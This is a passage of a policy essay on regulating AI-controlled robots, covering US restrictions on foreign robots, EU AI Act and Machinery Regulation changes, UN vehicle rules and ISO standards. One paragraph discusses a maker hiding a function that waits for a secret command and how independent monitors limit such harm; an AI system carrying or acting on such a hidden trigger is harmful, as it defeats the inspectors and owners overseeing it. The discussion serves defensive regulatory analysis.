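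Companies' views depend on whether they already manufacture in the United States. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026) summarises a MassRobotics poll of 14 companies, in which 43% expected to benefit and 43% expected harm. The adviser Georg Stieler told Demaitre that years of restrictions on Chinese drones had not led to an American maker of mass-market consumer drones. He added that China refines more than 90% of the rare earths used in magnets, which robot motors need. A ban on finished robots does not remove the dependence on China for these materials.

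### Technical rules for every robot

For Pahl, where a robot's data goes matters more than who built the robot. An American chassis that runs a foreign-hosted model, he argues, can leak as much as a foreign robot. The cost test would not catch this. A robot assembled in Ohio with 70% American parts could send its video to a server anywhere, while a German robot that keeps all its data on site would need an exemption. (A separate FCC rule bars certain chips and other components from companies named on the list, such as Huawei.)

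Pahl's remedy is better contracts, which protect only customers who can negotiate good terms. Technical rules could require the same things of both robots:

- The robot can work and stop safely without an internet connection.
- The maker declares every outside connection, and an inspector compares the declaration with the robot's actual traffic.
- Recordings stay on site unless the owner releases them.
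- Updates go to the owner's server first, and the owner decides when to install them.
- Remote control requires the owner's permission each time, and the robot logs it.

These rules would deal with careless design and unwanted data collection, which occur in every country. They would be weaker against a maker that hides its intentions. An inspector could watch the traffic for a month and miss a function that waits for a secret command, and a government could force a maker to add such a function in a later update. Limits set on site and enforced by an independent monitor would reduce the harm such a command could do, but they would not show that the function was absent.

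Country of origin is therefore a reasonable extra criterion for a power station or a military base, where a hostile government has a motive to interfere. The US Commerce Department's rule for connected cars is a narrower precedent than the FCC listing, because it applies to links with China or Russia and phases in its bans by model year. For an ordinary warehouse, technical rules would address more of the likely problems than restrictions based on origin. The FCC listing sets no security test for domestic robots, so it could block one new model and allow another with the same Bluetooth flaw because of where their parts were made.

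## Which international frameworks need to change, and how

A technical rule that applies equally to American and German robots must go into a text that both countries use. The table lists the main candidates.

| Instrument | Issuer | Binding? | What it offers for physical machines | What it lacks | Revision under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | No | Company-wide AI risk management | Response times, safe states, limits on live sensor data | Became a European standard in 2026 |
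| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | ISO | No | Stopping, speed and distance for industrial robots | Clauses on learned controllers | New edition in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | ISO | No | Service robots | A full treatment of balancing robots | Final draft to replace the 2014 edition |
| ISO 25874 | ISO | No | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | A final text | Second working draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | ISO and IEC | No | AI in and around safety functions | A settled answer on how much test evidence is enough | All three parts in draft |
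| IEC 62443 | IEC, with the International Society of Automation | No | Protection of industrial controls against intruders | Attacks through what a camera sees | New overview in draft |
| AI Act | European Union | Yes | Oversight, logs and incident reports for high-risk AI | Direct effect on most AI in machinery, since July 2026 | Amended in 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | European Union | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | Hazards, control systems, corruption of software | A definition of "self-evolving" | AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
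| UN vehicle regulations | WP.29 | Yes, in countries that apply them | Cybersecurity, updates and automated driving | Robots that are not road vehicles | Regulation on automated driving awaiting final adoption |

Most of the engineering requirements are in the standards, and the laws determine who has to follow them. A maximum response time in a voluntary standard would therefore have little force in Europe until a law gave companies a reason to meet it. A law that called only for a "safe" response would not give engineers a specific time limit.

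### One robot under two EU laws

The AI Act sorts AI systems by use and the Machinery Regulation sorts machines by hazard, so a robot with a learned controller can fall under both. Annex I of the AI Act divides the product laws it overlaps with into two sections. According to DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, products in Section A have to meet both the AI Act's high-risk duties and their own product law, while AI requirements take effect for products in Section B only once lawmakers have written them into the product law. Cars and aircraft were in Section B from the start, while machinery was in Section A until July 2026.

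In both sections, AI in a product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and only if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

The first test changed in 2026. An AI system now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count. A VLA that fetches crates improves efficiency, but it could also swing the robot's arm into somebody, so its maker would have to argue that the scanner and the runtime monitor prevent the injury. The second test is usually decisive, as three versions of the warehouse robot show.

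| Version of the robot | Does an outside body have to assess it? | Which law governs its AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional scanner stops it, and the VLA only does the work | No | The Machinery Regulation's general rules |
| A camera model that keeps learning detects people and stops it | Yes | The Machinery Regulation, with extra AI requirements by August 2028 |
| Its cameras also rate how fast each employee works | Not for that reason | The AI Act directly, for the rating software |

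The third version is high-risk because evaluating workers is on a separate list in the AI Act, which has nothing to do with machinery.

In the second version, a maker that froze the camera model and replaced it every month could argue that it has no duty to involve an outside body, because that duty covers safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour", an undefined term. If authorities accepted that argument, the robot would fail the second test and its camera model would not be high-risk, even though people's safety depended on it. A definition that covered every learned model in a safety function, frozen or not, would prevent this.

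### What the digital omnibus changed

The European Union regulation *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends both laws. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later.

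An amendment to the EU AI Act moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machines. The parts that still apply are mainly the classification test, a provision on real-world trials and the final provisions. Instead, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. Either can block a delegated act within two months.

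The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The "stop" button in Article 14 and the 15-day incident report in Article 73 will therefore apply to robots only in the form the Commission writes into those requirements.

The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the standards companies need in order to comply were late. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products.

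| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its own rules on self-evolving machines |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for listed uses, such as evaluating workers |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for products still in Section A, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

Until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised standards for AI, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act and get the same presumption of compliance. This avoids a formal gap in the rules, but standards written for every kind of high-risk AI, including software that sorts job applications, are unlikely to specify how soon a robot must brake.

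The change does not cover every robot. Surgical robots and walking toy dogs remain in Section A because they are regulated as medical devices and toys. The same VLA could therefore fall under one regime in a warehouse and another in an operating theatre.

### Should machines have one law or two?

Machine makers wanted a single regime because they already assess hazards, keep technical files and, for some products, pay an outside body to assess them. In Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, Hartmut Rauen of the German machine makers' association VDMA warned of burdensome double regulation. CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* describes a "double or even triple layer" of regulation for some companies.

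The cost estimates differ by a factor of roughly 15 to 25. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs where a company can build on existing systems, though ZVEI expects the real figure to be higher. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, and both associations favoured the change, so the saving is a weak argument for it until someone publishes a breakdown.

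A better argument is that a single risk assessment covering the machine and its AI is preferable to two separate ones. Whether an error by a vision-language-action (VLA) model matters depends on the arm's speed, the scanner and the braking distance, which someone assessing only the AI would not examine.

Trade unions and consumer groups wanted the AI Act to apply in full. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, argues that Section A automatically imposed the strictest duties and that Section B will give workers weaker, more fragmented protection. BEUC's *Preserving the scope of the AI Act* (2026) calls sectoral laws "ill-equipped to address AI-related risks". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* adds that harms from AI do not fit neatly into product safety law. A robot that stops more slowly for people in dark clothing or wheelchairs has a problem with its training data, which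 a machinery inspector may not know how to look for.

The omnibus does not exempt machines from protection. It requires the Commission to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but the critics are right that this is no longer automatic. It depends on whether the Commission's delegated acts are thorough and on time. If they are late, the AI Act's duties will not apply in their place. The list of articles that the delegated acts must reflect also omits Article 26, which covers companies that use high-risk AI. Under Article 26, an employer must tell workers before introducing such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. A warehouse operator that uses robots could escape those duties unless workplace law imposes them.

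Some supporters also had doubts. During the negotiations, VDMA warned that a partial solution could create more confusion than it removed, and it preferred the original provisions to a bad compromise. A single regime is better for robots, provided the Commission uses the delegated acts to add requirements the AI Act lacks, such as response times, safe exits from a task and tests after each update. If the Commission only copies the AI Act's wording into another annex, the change will save machine makers some paperwork without benefiting workers.

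### How WP.29 makes rules for cars

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, shows what binding international rules for machines can look like. It works through two treaties.

Under the 1958 Agreement, countries approve vehicles before sale. A manufacturer submits a model to one country's approval authority. The authority has the model tested against a UN Regulation and checks that the factory can keep building it the same way. Other countries that apply the regulation then accept the approval without repeating the tests. Because of this mutual recognition, a single approval opens many markets, which gives carmakers a strong commercial reason to support strict common rules.

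In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of having them approved in advance, and the regulator acts afterwards if a certification is wrong. The 1998 Agreement accommodates both systems. Members agree on a global technical regulation, and each decides through its own procedures whether to put it into national law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that adoption does not change American law automatically and that countries may keep stricter rules.

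In June 2026, after roughly ten years of work, WP.29 adopted rules on automated driving under both treaties. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US as supporters. The rules require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, monitor the cars after sale and equip them to record safety data. The central document is a safety case for a defined set of roads, speeds and weather conditions.

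The binding version is not in force yet. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, describes the text as a draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A member can still choose not to apply it.

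Sidley notes that the draft global text set no numerical performance limits and required no particular technology. For example, it stated that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", without specifying how often a sensor may miss a pedestrian. That leaves room for new designs, but two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. The FIA, the world federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

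### What a WP.29 for robots would take

No treaty covers robots in the same way. The 1958 Agreement covers wheeled vehicles and their parts, and the automated driving regulation applies to passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Experts at standards bodies write the rules for robots, and no government has promised to apply them.

The reasons are partly historical. Cars share public roads, cross borders and carry number plates, so every government already has an authority that can refuse to register an unsafe one. Industrial robots usually work inside factories, where workplace inspectors have jurisdiction, and nobody registers them. Robots also vary more than cars. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of risks and policy in the US, EU and UK, notes that cars are easier to regulate because they usually stay on roads. A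 humanoid robot may work in a factory and a hospital on the same day.

Copying WP.29 would take at least five things:

1. A treaty, or a new annex to an existing one, under which governments agree to accept each other's approvals.
2. Categories of robot, based on mass, speed, balance and access to the public, since one test cannot suit both a floor-cleaner and a 129 kg humanoid.
3. A responsible authority in each country. Perlo and colleagues consider this question a starting point and think it unrealistic to expect today's product-testing laboratories to judge embodied AI.
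4. Test methods that give the same result in Osaka and Stuttgart.
5. Rules for updates, because an approval that expires with every retraining would be worth little to another country.

The fourth is the bottleneck because governments are unlikely to accept a foreign approval for a humanoid robot while laboratories disagree about how to test whether it will fall over. A voluntary scheme could come first. Test laboratories already recognise each other's reports on electrical products under an IEC scheme, and could do the same for tests of a robot's stopping time or its resistance to false messages.

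WP.29 may cover some robots sooner. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes expert groups that reviewed existing regulations for driverless vehicles and concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need their own category. Delivery robots are the natural place to start, ahead of warehouse robots, because they encounter pedestrians on public streets just as cars do.

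### ISO 25874 and the gaps between robot standards

Until governments act, ISO's robotics committee is the closest thing to a world forum on robots. ISO lists 33 participating members and 23 standards under development. Five of the committee's working groups deal with safety requirements: for service robots, industrial robots, balancing robots, other industrial mobile robots, and features common to industrial and service robots. No working group has AI in its title, although the committee exchanges documents with SC 42, the committee that writes the AI standards.

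ISO 25874 covers the fifth of these subjects. ISO classes it as a "type B" standard, which deals with a safety topic across many machines. Type C standards, such as ISO 10218, cover one kind of machine. The comment period on ISO 25874's second working draft has closed. According to ISO's *Robotics*, the draft's scope includes service robots that people of any age or ability may use, but excludes industrial robots covered by ISO 10218, service robots covered by ISO 13482, and robots that fly, carry people, or have military or medical uses.

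With those exclusions, the draft would apply directly to few of the robots already on sale. It would matter much more if the type C standards referred to it. The warehouse robot becomes a service robot when it restocks a shop during opening hours, but it uses the same VLA in both places. If ISO 25874 defined how to measure a learned controller's response time, how to test a runtime monitor and what to recheck after an update, ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 could both cite those clauses and add their own limits. The robot's maker would then run one set of measurements and compare the results with both sets of limits.

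ISO's separate draft, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, shows why shared clauses would help. It excludes industrial trucks, balancing robots, floor-cleaners and anything outside an industrial workplace. These exclusions make sense because other texts cover those machines, but without shared clauses, five or six committees would each have to write their own rules for the same AI model.

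### The five gaps named in Singapore

Some proposals respond to what buyers and makers lack. In July 2025, Enterprise Singapore held a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore grouped their complaints into five gaps in a white paper. The right-hand column of the table lists where each gap could be addressed.

| Gap | What the white paper asks for | Where it could go |
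|---|---|---|
| Data governance and privacy | Common roles, privacy labels and records of training data | ISO/IEC 42001 for company duties, ISO/IEC 5259 for the data |
| AI safety and reliability | Defined moves to a safe state, checks after updates, audit trails | ISO/IEC TS 22440 and the Machinery Regulation |
| Workplace safety | Standard signals of a robot's intent, interfaces that do not overload supervisors | ISO 10218-2 and ISO 13482 |
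| Interoperability | Shared interfaces between robots, lifts and doors, with tests to verify them | ISO's groups on mobile robots and infrastructure |
| Certification | Tests for a defined setting, repeated over the robot's life | ISO 25874 |

Robots that cannot communicate with each other get in people's way, so interoperability is more than a convenience. At Changi General Hospital in 2018, robots from different manufacturers blocked each other in shared corridors because they had no common protocol. The hospital's experience led to Open-RMF, free software that coordinates mixed fleets, and Singapore now has a national standard for how robots exchange data with lifts and automatic doors. None of the instruments in the first table covers interoperability.

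Labeling emergency stops would help narrow the workplace gap without new technology. Singapore's workplace safety council recommends a label at every stop showing whether it halts one robot, a zone or the whole system. In a mixed fleet, a worker could otherwise press the nearest button and stop the wrong machine.

The white paper reports that companies wanted common terms and an agreed minimum of evidence rather than rigid rules, so that a maker does not face different demands from every customer. That is plausible, but both publishers work on standards and so have an interest in this finding, and ASTM launched a committee on AI in manufacturing in the same month. The workshop is good evidence of what frustrates companies in Singapore, but the paper contains no accident figures, so it is weaker evidence of what injures people.

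### Certification, liability and recorders

To protect the public, Perlo and colleagues recommend that national bodies certify robots before anyone can deploy them. Each robot would come with a "model card" describing its training, its safety test results and the settings it is designed for, and a government could forbid its use outside those settings. Requirements would rise with the risk, so a toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine.

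They also want the law to specify who is responsible when no person is controlling the machine. One model is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a company, usually the manufacturer, responsible for how a self-driving car drives. A similar rule for the warehouse robot would name one responsible party in advance, so an injured worker would not face a dispute between the VLA's developer, the robot's maker and the warehouse operator. But a warehouse operator can retrain the model or change the gripper, and car owners seldom make changes like these. Responsibility would then have to pass to whoever made the change, as it does under the Machinery Regulation.

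Because legislation is slow, Perlo and colleagues would let industry write standards in the meantime, including a requirement for "black boxes" that record the minutes before an accident. They call the data retention periods in the two EU laws contradictory, though a maker could satisfy both by keeping the data for a year. Their paper predates the omnibus, which removed much of the overlap for machinery. The call for certification still applies, because the Machinery Regulation lets most makers assess their own robots.

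### China, the ITU and international declarations

Perlo and colleagues leave out China, which has become one of the most active countries in this field. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up a standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI in late 2025, and China's first six national standards for humanoids followed within a year. Chinese experts also led work on ISO's 2026 performance standard for legged robots. According to the Singapore white paper, China is leading another ISO project, ISO 26264-1, on datasets for humanoids.

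Leading an ISO project means writing the first draft and steering the discussion. Each participating country still has one vote, so China cannot pass a standard alone. But the first draft determines which tests the others discuss, and a company whose robots already pass those tests has a head start. Countries that dislike the result can send more experts, which takes less work than writing a rival standard.

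The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is also working on embodied AI. Its technical recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. Because its expertise is in networks, it is better placed to specify how a robot measures a delayed or lost connection than how a humanoid performs physical movements such as sitting down.

Political declarations, such as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security and Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact", are more general. Their announced terms concern outside testing, human oversight and sharing information about incidents, and none is specific to physical machines. Sharing this information could still be useful if governments counted a robot's failure to detect a person as an incident, even when nobody was hurt.

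### Objections to early standards

Standards can require results instead of particular designs, which addresses the objection that writing them now would freeze immature designs. For example, a standard could require a robot to reach a stable pose within a stated time after losing its connection. A standard based on an early version of Agility's robot Digit might instead have required an external safety controller, which made the robot fall whenever the connection dropped. The UN's automated driving rules take the results-based approach to an extreme and contain hardly any numbers, but robot standards need some, such as protective distances.

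Others fear that standards favour large companies, which can afford to send engineers to committees for years. What a standard requires matters as much as who sits on the committee. If a standard demanded 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, a company with 1,000 robots could log those hours in 125 days, while a start-up with 40 robots would need more than eight years. If the standard instead accepted a simple, proven monitor that limits the AI, the start-up could test the monitor on a bench. Small companies gain little from having no standard, since each large customer then writes its own requirements.

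The third worry is that rules will split by bloc. The US listing of foreign-made robots, China's national standards and the EU's forthcoming AI requirements could each require a different machine. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that carmakers also worried that vehicles built for one market would be shut out of others. But common rules for cars have held up to some extent. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told WP.29 that the country's national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. World trade rules also require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist, with exceptions for national security. An ISO standard published before the national laws is therefore more likely to shape them.

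All three objections apply more to limits than to methods of measurement. Committees could already agree on how to time a stop and how to report a robot's falls or its monitor's interventions. Such methods suit most designs, cost a small company little, and allow countries with different limits to use the same test report. Committees can then set limits for one kind of robot at a time, starting with wheeled robots in closed workplaces, for which engineers have the most experience. For humanoids among the public, a standard could first require makers to publish their measurements, and add limits once there are enough results to compare.
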